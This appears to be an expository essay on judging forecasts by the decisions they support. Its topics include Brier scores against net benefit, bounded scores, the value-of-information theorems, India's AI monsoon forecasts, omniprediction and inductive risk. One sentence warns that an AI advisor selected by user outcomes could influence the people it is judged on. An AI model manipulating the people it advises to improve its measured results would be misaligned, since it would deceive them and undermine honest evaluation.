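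In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 900 have a 5% risk of a disease and 100 have a 20% risk, so 65 are expected to have it. Model A gives every patient a 6.5% risk, which is calibrated but doesn't separate the two groups. Model B separates them but overstates the difference, giving 1% to the first group and 60% to the second. Model A has the better expected Brier score, 0.061 against 0.076.

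With a treatment threshold of 10%, however, A recommends treatment for nobody and has a net benefit of zero. B selects the 100 patients at higher risk, of whom 20 have the disease and 80 do not, for a net benefit of 0.020 − 0.080/9 = 0.011. That is equivalent to finding 11 cases per 1,000 patients with no needless treatment at all. The ranking depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Model A | Model B | A model that gives the true risks | Treating everyone |
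|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.011 | 0.011 | −0.039 |
| 40% | 0 | −0.033 | 0 | −0.558 |

The Brier score is a sum over cost ratios, so A's lead of 0.0154 can be broken down by treatment threshold. At thresholds between 20% and 60%, B wrongly recommends treating the higher-risk group, which adds 0.0160 to A's lead. Between 1% and 5%, B wrongly leaves the lower-risk group untreated, which adds another 0.0014. Between 5% and 20%, B is ahead by 0.0020, so if every patient's threshold lies in that range, A's lead comes entirely from decisions that no one will make.

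No model in the table beats the one that gives the true risks. Hospitals can buy only imperfect models, and judging forecasts by the decisions they support changes only how imperfect models rank against each other.

### The dispute over the Brier score

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) made the same complaint in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, using a surgical example. Cancer has spread to the lymph nodes in 200 of 1,000 patients. Removing the nodes is a fairly benign procedure, while missing the spread leads to recurrence. A sensitive test finds 190 of the 200 cases but wrongly flags 400 healthy patients. A specific test finds only 100 cases and wrongly flags 40. The specific test has a much better Brier score (0.14 against 0.41), but at a threshold of 5% the sensitive test has the higher net benefit (0.169 against 0.098).

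The reversal occurs because switching to the sensitive test adds four false alarms for each additional case it finds (360 for 90), and a patient with a 5% threshold would accept up to nineteen. At a 20% threshold, the most a patient would accept is four, so the two tests tie.

A positive test is not a forecast of 100%, so the Brier score arguably treats the sensitive test unfairly. Assel and colleagues anticipate this objection by replacing each result with the share of patients with that result who have the disease. The gap shrinks, but the specific test still scores better, at 0.117 against 0.139. The same substitution also narrows the gap in net benefit. After a negative result on the specific test, 100 of 860 patients still have the disease, a risk of nearly 12%. A surgeon using a 5% threshold would therefore ignore the test and operate on everyone, for a net benefit of 0.158. The sensitive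 test still has the higher net benefit, but by much less than in the published comparison.

The Brier score also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, though one is often worse for patients than the other. In Assel and colleagues' example of two miscalibrated models, the model that underestimated risk had the better Brier score (0.154 against 0.171), but the model that overestimated risk had the higher net benefit at a 5% threshold. In a simpler example from Hoessly, the true risk is 10%, and a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score (0.100) than a forecast of 25% (0.1125). A patient who wants treatment at a risk of 5% or more would be far better served by the 25% forecast.

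The F1 score, another popular measure, has a similar problem. It combines the share of true cases that a test finds with the share of its positive results that are correct. In a cancer example from *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025), F1 was highest for a test with greater specificity, although missing a cancer could be fatal.

Assel and colleagues accept the Brier score as an overall measure of prediction quality and have used it themselves when building models, but they object to using it to decide which model should be used in a clinic. They also concede that using net benefit requires a subjective choice of thresholds and the assumption that, preferences aside, the benefits and harms of treatment do not vary much between patients.

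Flores and colleagues reply that the fault lies in the range of cost ratios, which an evaluator can change without giving up proper scores. If clinicians agree that thresholds below a or above b would be unreasonable, the evaluator can average regret over that interval alone. The calculation takes two Brier scores. Move every forecast outside the interval to the nearer end, and compute the Brier score. Do the same with the outcomes themselves, so that 0 becomes a and 1 becomes b, and subtract. With the missing factor restored,

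average regret from a to b = [Brier(clipped forecasts) − Brier(clipped outcomes)] / 2(b − a).

The bounded Brier score, applied between 5% and 20%, reverses the full Brier score's ranking of Models A and B. Clipping B's forecasts of 1% and 60% to that range gives 5% and 20%, which happen to be the true risks. B's average regret is 0.049, against 0.056 for A, which gives everyone the average risk. B is therefore 12% better than A on the bounded score, although it is 25% worse on the full one.

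The sensitive lymph-node test also does better on the bounded score, with an average regret of 0.059 against 0.093. Flores and colleagues report that the score ranks nearly all of Assel's tests and models as net benefit does at 5%. Their reconstruction is reliable for the yes-or-no tests, because those figures follow directly from the counts. It is less reliable for the four continuous models. The model labelled "well calibrated" has a worse Brier score than the one labelled as underestimating risk, which is the reverse of the original result, so they evidently did not recreate the same models.

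In the one exception discussed, operating on everyone has a higher net benefit than relying on the specific test at a 5% threshold. Averaged over thresholds from 5% to 20%, however, it has slightly more regret than the test (0.100 against 0.093), because at 20% operating on everyone is no better than operating on no one. Both rankings are correct, but they apply to different groups of patients, and someone still has to find out which group the hospital treats.

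Flores and colleagues argue that averaging net benefit over the interval would misdescribe how patients differ. Net benefit counts each true positive as one unit at every threshold. But men facing prostate treatment may agree on the value of survival and disagree about living with the side effects, so the net gain from a needed treatment would also differ between them. Regret with a fixed loss L allows for this difference. The choice between the two measures matters little at low thresholds, since averaging net benefit amounts to weighting regret by 1/(1 − c), which rises only from 1.05 at 5% to 1.25 at 20%.

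Flores and colleagues' case study concerns Tamoxifen, which doctors prescribe to prevent breast cancer in women at raised risk. Recommended risk thresholds for prescribing it range from 1.66% to 3%. They compared two logistic regressions with two machine-learned models, one of them modified to use an internal threshold of 2%. The modified model had clearly the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.042 against 0.026 for each of the others. Over the range of recommended thresholds it was the best, with a bounded log loss of 0.0123 against 0.0153. It remained the best under moderate changes to that range, yet a hospital that chose by the usual scores would have discarded it.

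A bounded score gives zero weight to thresholds outside the interval, so it is proper but not strictly proper. Model B receives no penalty for predicting a 60% risk for patients whose actual risk is 20%, which would mislead any user whose cost ratio lies outside the interval. An evaluator can guard against this by also reporting calibration.

### What researchers report and what the guidance recommends

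Few machine-learning researchers evaluate models in this way. Flores and colleagues used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to extract the measures reported in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 56% at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, reported accuracy. At the health conference CHIL, 79% reported AUC. Few papers used Brier scores or log loss for evaluation. The researchers repeated the analysis with a stronger model but checked only a few papers by hand.

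These counts are good evidence of what researchers usually do, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do it, because many conference papers introduce a general method that isn't tied to a particular decision. Flores and colleagues believe that most real uses involve separate decisions with uncertain thresholds, but they left the type of decision out of their summary because judging it required more complex reasoning. However, *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning* reports that researchers also seldom include decision curves in studies of diagnosing appendicitis in children, where the decision is clear.

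Current guidance for medical AI recommends measuring both statistical performance and clinical utility. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed whether 32 measures were proper, and whether they either described statistical performance alone or accounted correctly for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both requirements, and only F1 met neither. For every model, they recommend the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the risk estimates for patients with and without the disease, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps this list. Vickers co-wrote the guidance, so it is not an independent endorsement of net benefit.

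Their worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a study of 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, it achieved an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery. With its actual estimates, ADNEX puts 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones above that threshold, for a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 if every woman had advanced surgery. This gain is much smaller than an AUC of 0.91 might suggest. Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, using the model would spare 296 women an unnecessary operation but miss 20 women's cancers.

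Van Calster and colleagues also show how improper measures can mislead developers. ADNEX underestimated risk in this group, which had 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. When they recalibrated it, every strictly proper score improved, while most of the improper summary measures of classification got worse. A developer who relied on the improper measures would have kept the less accurate probabilities.

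### Measuring what happens to patients

Net benefit computed from old records assumes that doctors would act on the model at the stated threshold and that treatment would have the effects the threshold implies. Either assumption could be wrong. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues argue that evaluators should look at a model's effect on treatment decisions and patient outcomes, since a model may remain calibrated after deployment and still be useless for making decisions.

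A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening shows what this involves. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

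There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The researchers had set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just within that margin. The trial therefore supports using AI to save radiologists' time without a substantial increase in missed cancers, but it does not establish that AI reduces them.

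Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. A decision curve would show a clear improvement, since true positives rose and false positives did not. But the published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have surfaced later, and early treatment may have helped those women. Others might never have caused harm. Both kinds raise sensitivity equally, and the trial did not report deaths.

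Evaluation by outcomes is also slow and expensive. Even with more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up, researchers could not distinguish a 12% reduction from chance. They cannot run a study that large and long for every new version of a model, so most comparisons will still depend on old records and a well-chosen score.

Choosing the model whose patients did best in a trial would also breach consequence invariance, but choosing by net benefit or a bounded score on a fixed set of past cases would not. A model that reads mammograms has little opportunity to manipulate anyone, and few hospitals would give up trials to satisfy the rule. Selecting a general advisor by trial outcomes would be much riskier, because the advisor talks to the people whose outcomes it is judged by.

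## The case for neutral probabilities and stakes set by the user

A bounded score suits an evaluator who knows roughly which thresholds matter, as the doctors who prescribe Tamoxifen do. A public forecaster rarely knows this. A weather service, for example, cannot tell which listeners have savings, an irrigation pump or a second job, so it cannot work out the probability at which each should act. On this view, the forecaster instead supplies calibrated probabilities, as informative as the evidence allows, and users compare them with their own cost ratios. Elkan's engineering version is to learn plain probabilities and apply the costs afterwards, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended a version for scientists in 1956. Older theorems on the value of information provide theoretical support. In 2025 the Indian government put the idea into practice for 38 million farmers.

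### What a forecast is worth

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the argument prefigured in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in an article that Hosiasson published in 1931. The proof is short. Let e stand for a possible result of looking, and U(a | e) for the expected utility of act a given that result. People who decide before looking must pick one act for all results, and expect

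max over a of Σ P(e) U(a | e).

People who look first can pick the best act for each result, and expect

Σ P(e) [max over a of U(a | e)].

The second quantity is at least as large as the first, because someone who looks can still choose the same act whatever they find. It is strictly larger if some possible result would make a different act better.

In 1966, Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped found decision analysis, treated the difference between the two quantities as a price. It is the most that someone who cares only about average cost should pay for the information.

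Suppose frost strikes on 10% of spring nights. A forecast gives a 40% chance of frost on a fifth of nights and a 2.5% chance on the rest. Covering a crop costs 1 a night and prevents all damage. A frost on an uncovered crop costs a vegetable grower 5, an orchard owner 20 and a potato grower 2, so they should cover their crops when the chance of frost is above 20%, 5% and 50% respectively.

Without the forecast, the vegetable grower leaves the crop uncovered and loses 0.5 a night on average. With it, the grower covers the crop on nights when the forecast chance of frost is 40%, which costs 0.2 a night on average, and loses 0.8 × 0.025 × 5 = 0.1 to frost on the other nights. The total is 0.3, so the forecast is worth 0.2 a night. Without the forecast, the orchard owner covers the trees every night at a cost of 1. With it, the owner leaves them uncovered on four nights out of five. Covering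 then costs 0.2 a night on average and frost losses are 0.4, for a total of 0.6, so the forecast is worth 0.4. The potato grower leaves the crop uncovered with or without the forecast, so it is worth nothing to this grower, although it contains the same information about frost.

A perfect forecast would be worth 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1 to the three growers. The potato grower would therefore gain from better forecasting, but only once some nights had a stated probability above 50%.

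### When one forecast is better for every user

The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another regardless of what the user wants. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, built on a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if it lets the user do at least as well in every decision problem. Blackwell's theorem gives a single test for this that doesn't depend on anyone's payoffs. As QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, one signal is at least as good as another for every Bayesian user exactly when adding randomness to the first could produce the second.

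Suppose a radio station relays the frost forecast but drops a quarter of the 40% warnings at random. Listeners now get a warning on 15% of nights, and the chance of frost on the remaining nights rises to 4.7%. The broadcast is worth 0.15 to the vegetable grower (down from 0.2 with the original forecast), 0.05 to the orchard owner (down from 0.4) and still nothing to the potato grower. By Blackwell's theorem, no other grower could do better with the broadcast than with the original forecast.

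In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), Blackwell showed that for yes-or-no events, it is enough to compare forecasts by their false alarms and misses. If one frost forecast is at least as good as another at every ratio of the costs of these two errors, then it is at least as good for any decision about frost, including decisions with many options.

For many pairs of forecasts, neither passes the test against the other. Suppose a rival service gives a 20% chance of frost on half of nights and rules it out on the rest. It is worth 0.5 to the orchard owner, who no longer has to worry about frost on half of nights, but nothing to the vegetable grower. The original service has the better expected Brier loss (0.0675 against 0.080), yet the orchard owner should prefer the rival. *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) proposes two rankings that can compare more pairs, including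 in decisions between two actions, but a ranking that covers fewer kinds of decision also gives a weaker guarantee. A weather service that can afford only one of the two systems has to favour one of the two users. If it can run both and combine them, the combination is at least as informative as either.

### The same information, tilted

If the developers train the original forecaster with double weight on frosts, its 40% forecasts become 57% and its 2.5% forecasts become 4.9%. The potato grower, whose threshold is 50%, starts covering the crop on a fifth of nights, each time spending 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.8. This wastes 0.04 a night on average. The other two growers act as before, so nobody gains.

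| Loss from an unprotected frost | Acts above | Value of the honest forecast | With double weight on frost | With triple weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (vegetable grower) | 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 (orchard owner) | 5% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 (potato grower) | 50% | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

If frosts get triple weight, the 2.5% forecast becomes 7.1%, and the orchard owner covers the trees every night, as if there were no forecast. Developers who overweight frosts presumably want to help the people with the most to lose from them, but here the overweighting harms the orchard owner most.

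The tilted forecast is exactly as informative as the honest one by Blackwell's test, because the tilt is reversible. But Good's theorem assumes that people interpret the evidence correctly, so it does not apply to users who read the tilted number as the honest probability.

The theorem makes other assumptions that can fail. It assumes that evidence is free, but reading takes time and attention. In a trial in Maharashtra, farmers received up to a hundred text messages a month, which mixed weather forecasts with crop prices and advice, and did not change their behaviour. The theorem also doesn't cover forecasts that change the event they predict. Finally, it assumes that people maximise expected utility. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) also considers other theories of rational choice. On some of these, such as Lara Buchak's, a person who gives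 extra weight to bad outcomes can have reason to turn down free evidence.

Good's theorem concerns one person at a time, which is its most important restriction for public forecasts. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that information can leave a whole group worse off. For example, once everyone knows which houses will burn, nobody can insure them. Users' own stakes may also leave out harm to others. The owner of a factory that would leak chemicals into the river during a flood might count only the damage to the factory's machines when setting a threshold. Tilting the public forecast would be a poor remedy because it would mislead everyone else, but the problem is still an objection to letting users set all the stakes.

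### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Farmers who plant just after the monsoon arrives get a longer growing season and usually a better crop. If they plant too early, or a dry spell follows the first rain, the seed may fail. Before 2025, the main long-range public forecast was for the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at India's southern tip, which is only weakly correlated with its arrival elsewhere. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare used in 2025 to send farmers local forecasts each week.

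They model a forecaster who wants to help farmers but does not know their circumstances. Their first proposition uses Blackwell's theorem to show that if the probabilities are calibrated, every farmer does at least as well with them as with a yes-or-no forecast derived from them. A 30% chance that early rain will give way to a damaging dry spell may be too risky for a family that lives off one crop but acceptable to a family with a wage from town. A message that the true onset is "not expected" leaves out the probability that both families need.

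Calibration alone does not protect farmers who take forecasts at face value. They replace their own beliefs with the forecast, and lose out if their own beliefs were better informed. To prove that no farmer is worse off on average, Aitken and colleagues therefore assume that forecasts are calibrated and also include whatever the farmers believe the forecaster already knows. For the monsoon, this is mainly whether the rain has started.

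The usual baseline for a monsoon forecast uses the historical distribution of onset dates throughout the season, even after some of those dates have passed without onset. For one area of central India, it gives a 9% chance of onset in the week after 26 June in a year when the monsoon has not yet come, with most of the remaining probability on dates that have already passed. Aitken and colleagues remove those dates and rescale the rest, which raises the figure to 42%. A farmer who would prepare a field at a 25% chance should therefore do so, but would decide against it if relying on the 9% figure. The researchers call the corrected baseline the evolving-expectations model, and under their theory nobody should publish a forecast that fails to beat it.

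The researchers defined "onset" as the first five-day wet spell that is heavy enough by local standards and is not followed within 30 days by a ten-day dry spell with less than 5 mm of rain. Farmers in focus groups said they did not regard rain in April or May as the monsoon, so the researchers ignored wet spells before the official declaration of onset in Kerala.

In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested weather models on two definitions of onset, one based on local rain and the other on large-scale winds. At up to 15 days' notice, most models beat the historical average by about two days on the rain-based definition and by three to four days on the wind-based one. A team that wanted the most accurate forecast would have chosen the wind-based definition, but the rain-based one was more useful, despite being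 harder to predict, because farmers plant by the rain.

No single model was consistently the best, so the final system combines Google's NeuralGCM, the AI forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the evolving-expectations model. A regression on past seasons determines how much each contributes at each lead time. It also corrects for overlap, so that two models that share information are not treated as independent evidence. The correct way to combine sources depends on how they are related, not on anyone's stakes. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show that common formulas for combining reports of 30% and 80% give answers from 55% to 86%. Several of these answers lead to the same decision at a threshold of 50%, so a test at that threshold cannot distinguish them, but a user with a threshold of 60% would act on some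 and not others.

Aitken and colleagues graded the forecasts with the Brier score and the ranked probability score. The ranked probability score is the weekly counterpart of the continuous ranked probability score, and measures the accuracy of the probabilities that the rains will have come by each week. If the rains come in week three, a forecast that was certain of week two gets a penalty of 1 and a forecast that was certain of week one gets a penalty of 2, whereas the Brier score penalises both equally. Giving credit for near misses is a judgement about what matters to farmers, but both scores are proper.

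In tests that held out each season from 2000 to 2024 in turn, the combined forecast beat the fixed historical baseline by 5–10% on the Brier score and 20–25% on the ranked probability score, pooled over lead times of up to four weeks. At a lead time of one week, its Brier score was about 25% better than the fixed baseline's but only 15% better than the evolving-expectations model's. A good part of the apparent gain thus came from noticing that the monsoon had not yet arrived, which farmers could see for themselves. The AI models alone did not reliably beat the evolving-expectations model beyond the first week.

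Most of these seasons overlapped with the AI models' training data, which may make the results look better than they should, although the researchers found no sign that the models did better on those years. In older seasons, from 1965 to 1978, the gains were smaller and lasted for up to three weeks. The 2025 season was a cleaner test because the team archived its forecasts as it made them. The monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. The system predicted the pause and beat the fixed baseline by about 20% on both scores. Its accuracy was about normal for the period, and the margin was large because the historical averages did badly in an unusual year. The test also covered only one season, and in seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the rains had met the definition of onset before the first message went out.

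According to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026), 38.8 million farmers in 13 states received the forecasts by text message in five languages. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) puts the total cost at about 2.7 US cents per farmer, including testing different wordings. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* (March 2026) reported that the government planned to build the method into a national system.

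The programme shows how people can use values to choose what to forecast and accuracy to choose the probability. The researchers chose which event to forecast, how far ahead, and against what baseline according to what they thought mattered to farmers, which is close to applying a question weight. They then chose the probability for accuracy, without inflating the chance of a dry spell to account for the ruin dry spells cause, and left each farmer to decide how much risk to take. The farmers had less say over the question than over the decision. They took part in focus groups, but the researchers and the ministry defined the event, and a farmer whose crop fails after a seven-day dry spell would have needed a different definition.

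### Changed decisions or higher profits

Aitken and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge a forecasting programme for farmers by whether farmers change their decisions, not by whether profits rise. Good's theorem suggests that a changed decision is a sign of value, because free evidence is worth something only if it might change what a person does. Aitken and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the number of farmers who benefit on average from a forecasting system is at least as large as the average number who change a decision after a single forecast.

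Profits can be a misleading measure of a forecast's value, because farmers in a district share the same weather. Suppose a forecast correctly gives an 80% chance of flood, and each farmer spends 1 to prevent a loss of 5. The precaution saves 3 on average. But in one such season out of five there is no flood, and a trial held in that season would find that the forecast had cost every farmer 1. Enrolling more farmers would not help, since they would all have the same dry season. Researchers would have to repeat the trial over many seasons and regions. The Swedish mammography trial did not have this problem, because one woman's cancer is largely unrelated to another's.

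Risk-averse farmers may also accept lower average profits. A family that hears of a likely dry spell may buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a normal year. The protection makes the family better off, but its accounts will usually show a loss. Decisions are easier to measure precisely than harvests, which also depend on pests and prices.

The argument works only if the forecasts are calibrated, include what farmers already know, and are correctly understood. A false rumour of drought would also change decisions, mostly for the worse, so counting changed decisions makes sense only once a forecast has passed an accuracy check. The model also assumes that one farmer's choices don't affect another's income, which is doubtful when 38 million people may all want seed and labour in the same week.

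In surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31–52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts. Those figures are weak evidence without a comparison group, since farmers adjust their plans every year and may credit whatever message they remember. Randomised trials of earlier forecasts are more convincing. The Innovation Commission counts six, and in five of them farmers changed their behaviour. In Telangana, farmers who had expected a shorter season than was forecast cultivated more land and spent 34% more before the harvest, while those who had expected a longer season cut back. An average over both groups would have hidden much of the response. Food consumption rose by 7%.

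According to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics who helped design the Indian programme, estimated that such forecasts return more than $100 to farmers for each dollar the government spends. At 2.7 cents per farmer, a return of that size requires an average benefit of only about $2.70, and four randomised trials found gains of between $5 and $141. The estimate is plausible, but nobody has measured the benefit of the 2025 forecasts. The Innovation Commission's secretariat also belongs to the laboratory that helped build the system, so its summary of the evidence is not independent.

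### One predictor for many losses

The theorems of Good and Blackwell assume that the forecaster's probabilities are right, given the evidence. A trained predictor's probabilities are only roughly right, and its errors might occur where they harm a particular user most. Computer scientists have therefore asked whether a single predictor can serve many users whose loss functions were unknown during training. Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues named this goal omniprediction in 2022.

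*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) gives the formal definition. Let ℓ(a, y) be a user's loss from taking action a when the outcome is y. Users who believe a prediction q take the action that minimises

q ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − q) ℓ(a, 0).

Call this action k(q). For the vegetable grower, it is covering the crop whenever q exceeds 20%. Let C be a set of competing rules that go straight from the data to an action, such as "cover the crop if the evening temperature is below 4°C". A predictor p is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in a specified family,

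E[ℓ(k(p(x)), y)] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(c(x), y)] + ε.

Users who apply their own stakes to the shared forecast do almost as well as if someone had picked the best rule in C for each of them. Neither the orchard owner nor the potato grower needs a separate model, provided that C contains every rule they might have used instead.

The true probabilities would satisfy this condition for any C, but no one can learn them in general. Ordinary calibration is not enough, since a forecast of 10% every night is calibrated but does worse than the temperature rule. Gopalan and colleagues showed that a stronger property, multicalibration, suffices for a wide class of losses. It requires the predictor to stay calibrated within the many overlapping groups of cases that the rules in C define, such as cold evenings and clear evenings. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* also uses a fact that favours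 neutral forecasts: moving a predictor's probabilities towards the true ones never increases the expected loss of any user who acts on them.

Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proposed a related standard, decision calibration, in 2021. A predictor meets it if the losses that users calculate from the forecast match, on average, the losses they actually suffer when they act on it. Full calibration is very hard to achieve when there are many possible outcomes, but decision calibration requires only the part that affects decisions with a limited number of actions. The tilted frost forecast fails this standard. On a night when the forecast is 57%, the potato grower calculates an expected loss of 1.14 from leaving the crop uncovered, which is more than the price of covering it, but the actual expected loss is 0.80.

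Later work extends the guarantee. In *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026), Hu, Tian and Yang define omniprediction for more than two outcomes, which a forecast of the week of monsoon onset would need. *Panprediction* (2025) covers many tasks as well as many losses, so the guarantee could hold within each district as well as across the country.

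A predictor needs more data to serve all users. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) compares results for predictors that learn over T rounds. If there are finitely many rules and losses, and the losses are smooth in a technical sense that Brier and log loss satisfy, the total excess loss stays below a fixed multiple of log(number of rules × number of losses), however large T is. For arbitrary bounded losses, the known bound grows roughly as the square root of the product of T and that logarithm. If the logarithm is 10 and T is 10,000 nights, then ignoring constants, the bound on excess loss per night is 0.001 in the smooth case and about 0.03 in the general one. A grower's choice between covering and not covering the crop belongs to the general case, because the loss jumps at the threshold. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) points out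 that the family of proper losses includes the simple count of wrong decisions, so serving the whole family takes at least as much data as serving that one loss.

The promise is also weakest for users with the most lopsided stakes. The standard results scale every loss to between 0 and 1 and allow the same error ε for all. With an ε of 0.01, the orchard owner, whose loss of 20 is scaled to 1, might lose an extra 0.2 a night, which is half of what the forecast is worth. For someone who can spend 1 to prevent a loss of 2,000, the permitted error would be 20 a night, so ignoring the forecast and taking the precaution every night would be cheaper. On the rough figures above, reducing that error to 1 a night would take about 40 million nights of data. These are worst-case bounds, and a real predictor may do far better. But they do not rule out the argument that a predictor with limited capacity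 should learn some probabilities more carefully than others.

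## The objection that forecasts cannot be free of values

Indian farmers could apply their own stakes to the monsoon forecast because someone had supplied a probability. Many philosophers of science doubt that anyone can supply one without making value judgements. They reject the value-free ideal, which *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) defines as the principle that the justification of scientific findings should not rest on moral, political or other non-epistemic values. Their main argument concerns inductive risk, the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Elliott's *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* reviews the debate and concludes that the ideal is very hard to maintain in its traditional form. Even if that is right, we still need to ask which of the four kinds of weighting the argument supports.

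### Accepting a hypothesis and reporting a probability

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its classic form. Rudner did not rely on the familiar point that values guide the choice of research problems, since critics could reply that this choice comes before the science begins. The argument is instead about what scientists do with their evidence:

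1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
3. To accept a hypothesis, scientists must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Scientists, as scientists, therefore make value judgements.

In Rudner's example, an inspector should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Withholding the drug does far less harm than a death, so the inspector should withhold it even at a very small probability of contamination. The example justifies different thresholds for acting and, if an evaluator knows which decisions a forecast will inform, a threshold weight. It does not justify overstating the probability that the drug is contaminated.

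Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a batch of polio vaccine contains live virus. A doctor inoculating children might refuse any batch with a risk above one in a million, while a vet inoculating pet monkeys might tolerate one in a thousand. A single verdict on whether the batch is safe would therefore fail one of them, and the strictest user's standard would be wrong for everyone else. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should give both users the probability and let each decide. The same remedy applies to the conflict between the orchard owner and the potato grower.

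Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that determining that the probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, which again requires a judgement about how serious an error would be. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others, but conceded that the objection was weighty and might be fatal. Jeffrey also admitted that the proposal needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, and that it looked nothing like ordinary science, where physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

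Proper scoring rules provide a more direct answer to Rudner. Suppose the evidence leaves a forecaster evenly divided between a 5% and a 15% chance of contamination. The forecaster can report 10% without accepting either figure. The expected Brier loss is then 0.0025 higher than if the forecaster knew which figure was right, whereas reporting 15% to be safe would make it 0.005 higher. For a single decision, 10% is also the only probability a user needs, because the expected value of each option depends only on the average.

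The stakes do affect whether the forecaster should keep testing. A test that could distinguish 5% from 15% is worth much more for a vaccine than for belt buckles. Rudner's reply therefore justifies a question weight, which puts more effort into some questions than others. After the test, the forecaster should still report the honest probability.

### Labels that already contain a judgement

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) applies the argument to earlier stages of research, when scientists choose methods, classify data and select models. These choices affect any probability the scientists later calculate. Policymakers rarely see the choices, so they cannot weigh the risks of error themselves.

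Douglas's main example is dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978, researchers at Dow Chemical reported how many female rats had developed liver tumours after two years of exposure. A pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) read the same slides again in 1980, and seven pathologists read them for the paper industry in 1990. Douglas gives the number of rats with tumours in each reading, by daily dose in nanograms per kilogram of body weight:

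| Reading | No dioxin | 1 ng | 10 ng | 100 ng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978, Dow | 9 of 86 | 3 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| 1980, for the EPA | 16 of 86 | 8 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 33 of 47 |
| 1990, for the paper industry | 2 of 86 | 1 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

At 10 ng, the tumour rate exceeded the rate in unexposed rats by 30 percentage points in the first reading, 35 in the second and 16 in the third. The 1990 panel used a newer classification system, but its members still disagreed about some slides and classified those by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after that reading.

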